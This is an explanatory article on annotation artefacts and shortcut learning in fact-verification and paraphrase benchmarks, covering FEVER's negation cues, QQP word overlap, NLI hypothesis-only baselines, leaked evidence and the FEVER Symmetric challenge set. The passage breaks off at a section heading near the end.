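# Claim-only bias in fact verification and lexical overlap bias in paraphrase identification

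## What do fact verification and paraphrase benchmarks ask, and what is a shortcut?

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a body of text supports or refutes a claim. Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers measure progress on both tasks with benchmarks, which are public collections of examples labeled with the correct answers. FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a standard benchmark for fact verification, and Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is one for paraphrase identification.

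A model can score well on either benchmark without doing the intended task. In FEVER, the wording of a claim often predicts its label, so a model can do well without the evidence, which is called claim-only bias. In QQP, questions with the same words are usually duplicates, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This is called lexical overlap bias, where lexical overlap is the degree to which two sentences contain the same words.

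### Checking a claim against Wikipedia

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, published 185,445 claims about the contents of Wikipedia. One of them is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." Checking this claim requires two sentences, one from the Wikipedia page on the riots, which places them in Los Angeles County, and one from the page on the county, which describes it as the most populous in the country. Together they support the claim, so the correct label is SUPPORTS. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, give a simpler example, in which the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" is labeled REFUTES because it contradicts the sentence "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons."

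The third label, not enough information (NEI), covers claims that Wikipedia can neither support nor refute. Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to apply it strictly. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, and annotators should not use their own knowledge of the singer. Similarly, the labels are not TRUE and FALSE because a FEVER label describes how a claim relates to a text, and the same claim can deserve a different label when paired with a different text.

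In the full task, a system must find the right Wikipedia pages, select the relevant sentences and then choose a label. Thorne and colleagues' first system gave the right label with the right evidence for 31.87% of test claims, and the right label regardless of evidence for 50.91%. The test set contains equal numbers of the three labels, and NEI requires no evidence, so answering NEI every time would score 33.3% on either measure. Finding the evidence was the main difficulty. When the researchers supplied the annotators' own evidence sentences, the same kind of classifier chose the right label for 80.82% of the development set, which has the same balance of labels. Claim-only bias concerns the last step, choosing a label after the evidence has been found.

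FEVER became a standard test largely because of its size. Neural networks need many thousands of examples, and two earlier collections had only 106 and 300 claims. A third had 12,800, but its evidence was not in a form that a program could use. FEVER's training set is heavily skewed towards SUPPORTS, with 80,035 claims against 29,775 for REFUTES and 35,639 for NEI. Its makers held back another 19,998 claims for a public competition. Many later experiments drop NEI, which raises the score of a constant answer on balanced data from 33.3% to 50%, so an accuracy on FEVER is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels were used.

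### Matching questions on Quora

QQP comes from Quora, a website where users post and answer questions. When several people post the same question in different words, the answers are split among the duplicates and a reader may miss the best one. Quora released the data to help developers build systems that send users to an existing answer. The Center for Data Innovation illustrates the difficulty with "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a much longer question with the same meaning in another order.

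Each example is a pair of questions labelled duplicate or not duplicate. In the copy on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, "Why was Christopher Columbus considered a villain?" and a wordier version of the same question are labelled duplicates, while "What is software consulting?" and "What is Software consultant designation?" are labelled not duplicates. Some of these labels are debatable. In *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019) found some subjectivity in the labels when they reviewed their models' errors. They counted 404,290 labelled pairs, of which 63.08% are not duplicates. Answering "not duplicate" every time therefore scores about 63%, which is the baseline for judging any accuracy on QQP.

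QQP became more widely used in large part because Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included it in *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language tasks with a public ranking. They took existing datasets that the field already considered challenging. QQP supplied about 364,000 training pairs and 391,000 test pairs, and any research group that wanted a place in the ranking had to train on it.

### Correlations in data and shortcuts in models

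Researchers usually score models on these benchmarks with an in-distribution test, which uses examples collected in the same way as the training data. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this condition as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the label, which means that every combination of input and label is as likely in the test data as in the training data. Any regularity in the training data, even an accidental one, therefore appears in the test data too, and a model can raise its score by exploiting it.

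Suppose that most claims containing "did not" carry the label REFUTES. The phrase then predicts the label, even though the evidence would support many claims that contain it. This is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the dataset but does not determine the right answer. When the link comes from how people wrote or selected the examples, it is an annotation artefact. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists other names for much the same thing, including "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics". Although an artefact does not make any single example wrong, the sample as a whole contains too many examples of certain kinds, as Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) argue in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

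A shortcut is a decision rule, based on a spurious correlation, that a model uses. The correlation exists in the data whether or not any model uses it. Two models trained on the same data may rely on the correlation to different degrees, so finding it in the data does not show that either model has learned the shortcut.

Researchers look for shortcuts in the data with a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of the input that the task should require. For example, a claim-only classifier is trained and tested on FEVER claims without the evidence. Schuster and colleagues' version reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Such a result shows that the claims contain usable cues, but not whether a model with access to the evidence would use them. To examine a model, researchers build a challenge set, a test set in which a known spurious correlation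 no longer predicts the label. If a model does well in-distribution but badly on the challenge set, a shortcut is a likely explanation.

### The older models

Experiments from before about 2022 repeatedly use the same few models, which differ mainly in how much they can represent beyond the individual words. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) compares most of them.

- A bag-of-words (BOW) classifier reduces a sentence to its word counts and discards the order, though some versions also count pairs of neighbouring words.
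- A BiLSTM is a recurrent neural network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions, so its encoding of each word reflects the words around it.
- ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) encodes two sentences with BiLSTMs and passes the results through further layers that compare them.
- BERT is a larger network of the Transformer type. Its makers first trained it to fill in missing words in a corpus of over three billion words, and users then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the examples of one task.
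- RoBERTa has BERT's design but a revised first stage of training, which drops one of BERT's two exercises and varies the missing words.

More complex models did not always do better on QQP. Sharma and colleagues got their best result, 83.4%, from a small neural network that works on a bag of words. Their best BiLSTM reached 82.3%, and giving the same answer for every pair scored 63.1%. If word order mattered in many of the pairs, the BiLSTM would probably have scored higher than the bag-of-words network.

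### Precedents in natural language inference

Both biases had already been found in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. FEVER's last step has the same form, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis.

The two largest NLI datasets of the time were SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs, and MNLI, with over 400,000 pairs from more varied sources. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three new sentences, one for each label (entailment, neutral and contradiction). Gururangan and colleagues found that workers developed habits in writing these sentences. They produced contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "never", or by writing that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For neutral sentences, they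 added a purpose or cause that the premise left open. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the sample answers for SNLI described two running dogs as "animals outdoors".

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple bag-of-words classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure how much these habits reveal. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently did the same with a BiLSTM. All accuracies below are for three-label classification. Poliak and colleagues' MNLI accuracies come from the development set, and the rest come from test sets.

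| Dataset | Most frequent label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same sources as training | about 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, different sources | about 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Without the premise, both classifiers scored roughly twice as high on SNLI as always giving the same answer would. Poliak and colleagues tested eight more datasets, and their model beat the most frequent label on six of the ten. It gained nothing on the other four, so the weakness is common but not inevitable. The weakness can also occur when no person wrote the hypotheses. On one two-label dataset, which its makers generated automatically from older annotations, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the most frequent label and 80.6% for the best published result using both sentences.

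These figures describe the datasets. Gururangan and colleagues also examined full models by splitting the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The strongest of three full models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap suggests this, though examples without an obvious cue may also be harder for other reasons.

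Wang and colleagues provided a useful control by testing hypothesis-only classifiers, trained on SNLI and MNLI, on 1,100 diagnostic pairs that they wrote themselves, taking care to limit superficial cues. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, below the 42% they would have scored by always answering entailment. The patterns they had learned from the crowd workers' sentences did not help them on sentences from another source.

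McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined a rule that uses both sentences: if all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, answer entailment. The rule is right for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but wrong for the same hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge." Training on MNLI does little to discourage the rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit it and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

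Their challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. A third of them target this general overlap rule, and the rest target two narrower versions of it. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, in equal numbers, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT reached 84% on MNLI's own three-label test, where the most frequent label gives about 35%. On the general overlap pairs in HANS, it was right 95% of the time when the answer was entailment and 16% when it was not. ESIM scored 98% and 1%. A program that always applied the overlap rule would score 100% and 0%. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs varied by sentence type. It was 39% on one type of sentence with "and" and 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object.

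Difficulty alone would not make the models' errors so lopsided. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to crowd workers, who found it fairly hard and got 76% correct overall. But their accuracy was nearly the same on both labels, at 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment.

Researchers are still studying the NLI cues, and hypothesis-only baselines appear in new work such as *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). These baselines do poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose hypotheses were written by annotators to fool strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) that when every noun is removed, current language models still keep more of their accuracy on MNLI than on Adversarial NLI. They traced the difference to cues in MNLI.

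### Half the input, or both halves without their structure

Claim-only bias in FEVER is the hypothesis-only problem with the claim in place of the hypothesis. The rule ignores the evidence. Lexical overlap bias in QQP resembles the problem that HANS exposed, because the rule uses both questions but ignores their structure. It therefore treats "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" as paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues built PAWS, a challenge set for paraphrase identification, around pairs of this kind.

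This difference affects how to test for each bias. A cue in the claim remains when the experimenter removes the evidence, so a claim-only classifier will find it. Overlap exists only between two sentences, so removing one question from a QQP pair also removes the overlap. A partial-input baseline could therefore score no better than a constant answer on a dataset where counting shared words works very well. Detecting the overlap shortcut requires question pairs that share nearly all their words, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings.

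## How can a classifier judge a claim without reading the evidence?

A claim-only classifier can do better than always giving the same label only if the claims differ between labels. In FEVER they do, and much of the difference comes from the instructions annotators followed when writing the claims.

### Writing claims by altering true sentences

Thorne and colleagues split the work into two tasks, writing and labelling. For the writing task, they took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and gave each annotator one at random. The annotator used it to write several short claims, each stating a single fact about the page's subject. Claims that merely shortened the source sentence would be trivial to check, so the annotator also received a "dictionary" containing the opening sentence of every page linked from the source sentence. For example, a sentence about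 Canada's forests and tundra came with a definition of tundra that mentions low temperatures, and an annotator combined the two into "Parts of Canada are subject to low temperatures." At this stage, annotators were asked to write only true claims.

The annotators then altered their claims in six ways, which Thorne and colleagues call mutations. The examples below come from their guidelines, lightly edited. The last column gives what follows logically if the original claim is true.

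| Mutation | Altered version of "Barack Obama toured the UK" | If the original is true, the new claim is |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | true |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU (the UK was then a member) | true |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before | false |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France | open |
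| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | open |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London | open |

Negation is the only one of the six changes that reliably turns a true claim into a false one. Substituting one country for another in a claim about where Obama went may also make it false, but he could have visited both the UK and France.

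In the second task, annotators who had not seen the source sentence compared each claim with Wikipedia and chose a label. Nobody assigned labels by mutation type, so the link between negation and REFUTES was unintended. It arose because the mutations started from true claims. A true claim containing "did not" usually comes from negating a false claim, and the procedure supplied few of those.

The labelling rules probably strengthened the link. An encyclopedia rarely lists what did not happen, so an invented positive fact is hard to refute. Under the guidelines, a list of someone's jobs could not refute the claim that the person was a lawyer, because the list might be incomplete. Annotators could refute a claim that an actor appeared in a certain film only if the actor was born after its release or debuted years later. Many false claims worded positively must have ended up as NEI for this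 reason, as "Shakira is Canadian" did. A false claim worded negatively is much easier to refute, because one positive sentence is enough. In the guidelines' example, a sentence about the film's seven Academy Awards refutes "Schindler's List received no awards".

Thorne and colleagues noticed part of the problem during trials, when most annotators struggled to write negations that did more than add "not". To discourage this, they redesigned the interface to show all six mutations at once and highlight any that contained "not". This may have led some annotators to write "failed to", "refused to" or "unable to" instead. These phrases make the claims more varied, but they predict the label just as well as "not", because the annotator is still negating something true.

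### Scores with and without evidence

Claim-only BERT scored 61.7% on FEVER's development set with three labels. Schuster and colleagues compared it with two systems that use evidence: Thorne and colleagues' original system and NSMN, an ESIM variant that was the leading system in FEVER's public competition.

| Model | Input | Accuracy, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | none | 33.3% |
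| InferSent, random embeddings | claim | 54.1% |
| InferSent, GloVe embeddings | claim | 57.3% |
| BERT | claim | 61.7% |
| Thorne and colleagues' system | claim and evidence | 52.1% |
| NSMN | claim and evidence | 69.7% |

All three claim-only models beat the original system, and BERT scored within eight points of NSMN. The comparison with the original system understates how useful evidence is, because that system's 52.1% reflects errors in finding evidence as well as in classifying claims.

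A fairer comparison gives the model suitable evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) does this with RoBERTa, which scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% from the claim and evidence together. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3%. When the NEI claims were removed, leaving only SUPPORTS and REFUTES, RoBERTa scored 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% with evidence, against 50% for a constant answer.

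Evidence therefore helps a great deal, even on a dataset with strong cues in the claims. However, the model may still use the evidence only when the claim contains no cue, and the challenge set FEVER Symmetric tests for this.

### Wording or world knowledge

A classifier could also do well on claims alone by using facts learned in training. The text used in BERT's first stage of training included Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims. In a talk on their work, Schuster and colleagues gave the example "Trevor Griffiths was born on April 4, 1935", which BERT labelled correctly without evidence even though the claim contains no obvious cue.

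They used InferSent to separate the effect of world knowledge from the effect of wording. This model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines the embeddings into a representation of the whole sentence. One version used GloVe embeddings, which researchers compute from how often words occur near each other in a large collection of text. These embeddings contain some information about the world, such as which country a city belongs with. The other version started with random numbers for each word, so it could learn only from FEVER's training claims.

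The GloVe version beat the constant answer by 24.0 points, and the random version beat it by 20.8. A model with no outside knowledge therefore achieved most of the gain. Schuster and colleagues conjectured that world knowledge is not the main reason claim-only classifiers succeed.

This conclusion is reasonable for InferSent but weaker for BERT, which scored another 4.4 points above the GloVe version. BERT contains more knowledge than GloVe but also represents sentences better, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the gain. Even the 3.2-point difference between the InferSent versions is not purely due to knowledge. GloVe gives similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways, so a model that has learned to associate "unable" with false claims may do the same with "incapable", and that part of the gain would come from wording.

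Random embeddings also don't rule out that the model memorised facts from the training claims. Thorne and colleagues had limited this by putting all the claims written from any one Wikipedia page in the same part of the dataset, so a model is never tested on claims from a page used in training. The experiment shows that wording is enough for a large gain, but not that a model with far more knowledge would rely on wording as much. Today's large language models can judge many such claims from memory.

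### Finding the give-away phrases

To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues counted short word sequences in the training claims, mainly bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words). The obvious measure is p(l|w), the proportion of a phrase w's occurrences that carry the label l, but it favours rare phrases because a phrase that occurs only once has a p(l|w) of 1 for whichever label it carries.

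They therefore ranked phrases by local mutual information (LMI), which also takes frequency into account:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

|D| is the total number of phrase occurrences in the dataset. p(w, l) is the number of times phrase w occurs with label l, divided by |D|, and p(l) is the number of occurrences of all phrases with label l, divided by |D|. The logarithm is zero when the phrase occurs with the label at the same rate as phrases overall, and it grows as the phrase becomes a better predictor of the label. Multiplying by p(w, l) gives more weight to phrases that appear in many claims.

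The following invented example has 10,000 bigram occurrences, 2,000 of them in refuted claims, so p(REFUTES) is 0.2. The logarithms are natural.

| Phrase (invented counts) | Occurrences | In refuted claims | Proportion refuted | LMI for REFUTES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.0111 |
| in the | 400 | 84 | 0.21 | 0.0004 |
| never juggled | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

For "did not", the calculation is 80/10,000 × log(0.80/0.20) = 0.008 × 1.386 = 0.0111. For "never juggled", it is 2/10,000 × log(1.00/0.20) = 0.0002 × 1.609 = 0.0003.

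Ranking by proportion would put "never juggled" first, although it occurs only twice. Even if wording were unrelated to the label, a phrase that occurs twice would have a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of being in refuted claims both times, and a large dataset has thousands of phrases this rare. Ranking by the number of refuted occurrences would put "in the" first, although it is almost useless for predicting the label. LMI ranks "did not" far above both.

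The next table gives some of the values that Schuster and colleagues published, with LMI in millionths. For comparison, about 20% of FEVER's training claims are labeled REFUTES, 55% SUPPORTS and 25% NEI, while each label makes up a third of the development set.

| Bigram | Label | LMI, training | LMI, development | Proportion with label, training | Proportion with label, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
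| did not | REFUTES | 1478 | 1038 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | REFUTES | 721 | 743 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| refused to | REFUTES | 638 | 679 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| failed to | REFUTES | 613 | 220 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| united states | SUPPORTS | 271 | 268 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| least one | SUPPORTS | 269 | 267 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| person who | SUPPORTS | 162 | 135 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| worked with | NEI | 221 | 129 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
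| award winning | NEI | 98 | 208 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| wyatt earp | NEI | 96 | – | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The strongest cues predict REFUTES, and nearly all of them are negations. A classifier can therefore easily label a claim such as "Quinoa did not originate in South America" without any information about quinoa. The best cues for SUPPORTS seem to come from the instruction to make a claim more general. Someone who knows of a particular windstorm in Stanley Park can write that there has been "at least one", and a vaguer version of a true claim is still true. "United states" is only a weak predictor, but it is on the list because it is so common that its LMI is high. The proportion is therefore worth reading alongside the LMI.

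Between training and development, the proportions rise for REFUTES and fall for SUPPORTS because REFUTES is more common in the development set, not because the negations became better cues. According to Schuster and colleagues' talk, 83% of training claims containing "did not" are refuted, 11% are supported and 6% are NEI. If the three labels were equally common, 90% would be refuted, which matches the development set. The cue is equally strong in both sets, so a model can use it to score better on an in-distribution test.

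The cues for NEI are less stable. Several are names, such as "wyatt earp", "will ferrell" and "tim rice", that do not occur in the development claims, so a model that had learned to answer NEI when it saw them would gain nothing there. Keeping each Wikipedia page in one part of the dataset seems to have worked against name cues, but it cannot remove "did not", which annotators used for every sort of page.

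Schuster and colleagues also estimated how many claims the cues affect by searching the development set for the 1,000 bigrams with the highest LMI for each label. About 34% of refuted claims contained a bigram from the REFUTES list, 33% of supported claims contained one from the SUPPORTS list, and 16% of NEI claims contained one from the NEI list. If a classifier labelled all of these claims correctly and guessed evenly among the three labels on the rest, it would score about 52%. BERT's 61.7% must therefore also come from other sources, such as single words, longer patterns or knowledge.

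### Datasets that tried to avoid the cues

Later datasets differ greatly in how well a classifier can predict their labels from the claims alone. Because the labels are often unevenly distributed, the table gives the gain over always choosing the most frequent label. The two-label FEVER score is from RoBERTa, and the others are from BERT.

| Dataset | Labels | Claim-only accuracy | Most frequent label | Gain in points |
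|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 3 | 61.7% | 33.3% | 28.4 |
| FEVEROUS | 3 | 58% | 56% | 2 |
| AmbiFC, early version | 3 | 62.2% | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| FEVER | 2 | 79.1% | 50% | 29.1 |
| AmbiFC, early version | 2 | 71.7% | 68.6% | 3.1 |

FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER, has 87,026 claims, which a system must check against Wikipedia's tables as well as its text. As in FEVER, annotators wrote claims and then altered them, but the claims they started from could now be false. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) told the annotator whether the first claim for each passage should be true or false, in equal numbers, because annotators left to themselves tend to write true claims. The annotator later altered an earlier claim, and negating a false claim can produce a true one.

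Aly and colleagues also changed the rule for refutation. Annotators labelled a claim as refuted if, given the evidence, they thought it would have misled them. "Shakira is Canadian" counts as refuted under this rule. More positive claims can then carry the label REFUTES, which should weaken the label's link with negation. During annotation, the researchers kept measuring the association between words and verdicts, and found no strong one. The altered claims still leaned towards REFUTES, but the published dataset does not mark which claims were altered.

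AmbiFC's claims come from questions people had typed into a search engine. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) asked workers to turn yes-or-no questions into statements while keeping as many of the original words as possible. "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." The workers had no true sentence to negate and little freedom in their wording.

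Some skewed phrases remained, though. "Has never" strongly favoured one label, but it and similar phrases affected less than 2% of the data. "There is" occurred in about 10% of the examples and had a high LMI for SUPPORTS. Its split between supported and refuted has a reported entropy of 0.86 bits, where 1 bit would be an even split. This corresponds to about 72% supported, only slightly more than the most frequent label's overall share of 68.6%.

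The small gains on FEVEROUS and AmbiFC are good evidence that their claims reveal less than FEVER's, but they exaggerate the difference somewhat. A constant answer scores 56% on FEVEROUS, leaving 44 points to gain, compared with 67 on FEVER. Accuracy also misses cues too weak to change the best guess. In AmbiFC, where about 60% of the examples are neutral and 13% refuted, a phrase could triple the chance of refutation and "neutral" might still be the best answer. As a share of the possible gain, claim-only BERT still achieved about 43% on FEVER and less than 5% on each of the other two datasets with three labels.

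SciFact is a collection of scientific claims in which people wrote the negations. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that claim-only models trained on it scored well above both random guessing and always choosing the most frequent label. When the same models were trained on claims that a program had generated and negated, they scored close to random guessing. This suggests that the program did not reproduce the human writers' cues. But both tests used SciFact's original claims, so the generated claims may contain different cues that did not help the models there.

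### Regularities in real claims

Other datasets pair claims that people actually made with verdicts from professional fact-checkers. Liar-Plus contains statements from the American website PolitiFact, and MultiFC has claims from 26 fact-checking websites. Models can partly predict these verdicts from the claims alone, even though annotators didn't write the claims.

Thorne and Vlachos found that RoBERTa did better on Liar-Plus and MultiFC without the second text that these datasets supply. On Liar-Plus, it scored 28.7% from the claim alone and 20.5% with the second text. With the verdicts reduced to true and false, the scores were 72.6% and 70.5%. On MultiFC, they were 46.0% and 44.8%. Thorne and Vlachos point out that the second text is not real evidence, unlike the text in FEVER. They do not give the share of the most frequent label for either dataset, so it is impossible to say how much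 the claims reveal.

Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *X-FACT*, report a baseline and test whether the cues carry over to other sources. Their dataset has 31,189 claims in 25 languages, with seven possible labels. They use macro F1, which scores each label based on the model's misses and false alarms and then averages those scores equally, so their figures are not comparable with the accuracies above.

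| X-FACT test set | Most frequent label | Claim only | Claim and search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same languages and websites as training | 6.9 | 38.2 | 38.9 |
| Same languages, other websites | 10.6 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Other languages | 7.6 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

The claim-only model gained 31.3 points on familiar websites but only 5.6 on unfamiliar ones in the same languages, so most of what it had learned was specific to particular websites. Each website has its own topics, style and typical verdicts, and a model may link a claim to its website and predict the verdict that is common there. Search results added very little, and random results gave 37.5 on the familiar websites, almost the same as relevant ones. This was partly because the results were short extracts. Gupta and Srikumar examined 100 Hindi claims and judged that only 45% of the extracts contained enough information to settle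 the claim, whereas the full web pages would have been enough for 83% of the claims.

According to Thorne and Vlachos, FEVER's cues come from its annotators' mental shortcuts, while those in Liar-Plus and MultiFC reflect political viewpoints. There is no reason for a FEVER cue such as "did not" to signal falsehood in ordinary writing, so a model that relies on it will fail outside the dataset. A pattern in political claims, however, may continue to hold for new claims from the same speakers, and could help an editor decide what to check first.

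These patterns cannot replace verification, since a politician who is usually wrong is sometimes right. They also partly reflect which claims fact-checkers choose to check. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, collected 20,274 verdicts from PolitiFact and found that less than 10% of the claims it selected in 2021 were correct. A model trained on such data learns to label nearly every claim false, which fits PolitiFact's selection but not what people say in general.

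### Cues in the evidence

Evidence can also reveal the label. FEVER's NEI claims come without evidence because the annotators found none, so anyone who trains a model on them has to supply some. Thorne and colleagues tried using a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia and, separately, a sentence from the page most similar to the claim. Their classifier reached the 80.8% given earlier with sentences from the most similar page and 88.0% with random ones, where a constant answer scores 33.3%. Random sentences made the task easier because they are usually about something other than the claim, and a model can recognise NEI by the difference in topic. In the full system, which had to find its own evidence, the classifier trained on random sentences gave the right label with the right evidence for 23.5% of claims, compared with 32.6% for the classifier trained on sentences from the most similar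 page.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied this problem on SciFact by keeping the claims the same and changing only the evidence that accompanied the NEI examples. A DeBERTa model trained with a fixed "no evidence" marker in those examples recognised NEI perfectly when the test used the same marker. It recognised none of the 54 test examples in which the evidence was related to the claim but did not settle it, as two human annotators had confirmed. Random guessing would get about a third of these right. The model gave the correct label an average probability of only 1.3%. Training with unrelated passages raised the proportion it recognised to 22%, and training with passages that closely resembled the claim raised it to 69%.

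Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer kind of language model trained to follow instructions, handled the difficult cases well before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the marker alone, it failed in the same way as DeBERTa in all five runs. Fine-tuning on a mixture of evidence types prevented most of the damage.

In datasets of real claims, the evidence may contain the verdict. The evidence in MultiFC consists of short extracts from Google results for each claim. By the time of the searches, fact-checkers had already published their findings, and other websites had repeated them. For a story about a woman supposedly found on a desert island through Google Earth, one extract includes the words "The story is a hoax." Another, from Pinterest, describes the story as fake news. Glockner and colleagues use the term "leaked evidence" for evidence containing information that existed only after someone had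 checked the claim.

An automatic search for fact-checking websites' addresses and telltale phrases found leaked evidence for 69.7% of MultiFC's 16,244 false or misleading claims. A manual check of the extracts found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 claims the search had flagged and 32 of 100 it had not. Combining these figures gives a rough overall estimate of 77%.

Glockner and colleagues then trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the extracts alone, without the claim. It was right for 59.2% of the claims with leaked evidence and 23.0% of those without. Adding the claim raised these scores to 59.3% and 25.9%. They do not report the share of the most frequent verdict in each group, but they say that no single verdict dominates the PolitiFact data. They also compared leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims, which rules out a difference in the mix of verdicts, and the model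 again did better with the leaked evidence. It was mostly relying on a verdict that somebody else had reached, which is poor preparation for new claims that nobody has checked yet.

Removing the leaked extracts would not solve the problem, because there is often no other evidence to replace them. Glockner and colleagues studied how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false or misleading claims. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49 cases they had to trace where the claim came from and show that its source was unreliable or did not support it. For example, no existing document contradicted the claim that half a million sharks could die for the sake of a COVID-19 vaccine. The fact-checkers refuted it by showing that it rested on a false assumption about the vaccines' ingredients, and their article then became the counter-evidence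 that a search engine would find.

Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets and found none that combined real misinformation with sufficient evidence that was free of leaks. Six had sufficient evidence but no real misinformation. Their creators had produced the false claims by altering true ones, rewording search queries or using a game, which ensured that counter-evidence existed. FEVER's creators ensured this too by having annotators alter sentences from Wikipedia, and this method filled the refuted claims with "did not" and "failed to".

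## How does FEVER Symmetric remove the cue in the claim, and what did it show?

Schuster and colleagues built FEVER Symmetric to test whether models that see the evidence still rely on cues in the claim. In this challenge set, every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a phrase such as "did not" in the claim occurs equally often with both labels.

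### Building a group of four pairs

Each group starts from a pair in FEVER, such as the Magic Johnson claim and the sentence that refutes it. The researchers wrote a new claim that this evidence supports, and new evidence that supports the original claim and refutes the new one. Combining the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs.

| | Original evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | New evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
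|---|---|---|
| Original claim: "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |
| New claim: "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |

The new claim and new evidence have the same label as the original pair. The two crossed pairs, which match each claim with the other claim's evidence, have the opposite label. For "Tim Roth is an English actor", the researchers changed "English" to "American" in both the claim and the evidence, so each claim is supported by its own evidence and refuted by the other claim's evidence.

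### Why a rule that reads one sentence scores 50%

A rule that reads only the claim must give "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" the same answer in both pairs that contain it. One pair is labeled SUPPORTS and the other REFUTES, so the rule gets exactly one of them right. The same is true of the new claim, so the rule gets two of the four pairs right and scores exactly 50% on any collection of complete groups. Each piece of evidence also appears once with each label, so a rule that reads only the evidence scores 50% too.

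A rule that guesses at random does no better on average. If it answers SUPPORTS with probability s and REFUTES with probability r for a given claim, its expected number of correct answers on the claim's two pairs is s + r. This sum is 1 if the rule uses only those two labels, and less than 1 if it sometimes answers NEI, because no pair in the set has that label.

The argument applies however the rule works, whether it uses the phrase "did not" or memorised Wikipedia content. Every phrase in the claims has p(l|w) = p(l) = 0.5 and therefore an LMI of zero.

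However, the argument does not cover rules that compare the claim with the evidence. In the Tim Roth group, each claim shares one more word with the evidence that supports it than with the evidence that refutes it, so counting shared words could separate the labels without any understanding of the sentences. This would fail in the Magic Johnson group, where the original claim shares "Lakers" with the evidence that refutes it. Groups like Tim Roth's seem to be more common. Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, examined 316 claims from FEVER Symmetric and found explicit negation words in only 22. Most of the matched claims differed by a noun or a date.

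### Selecting and checking the pairs

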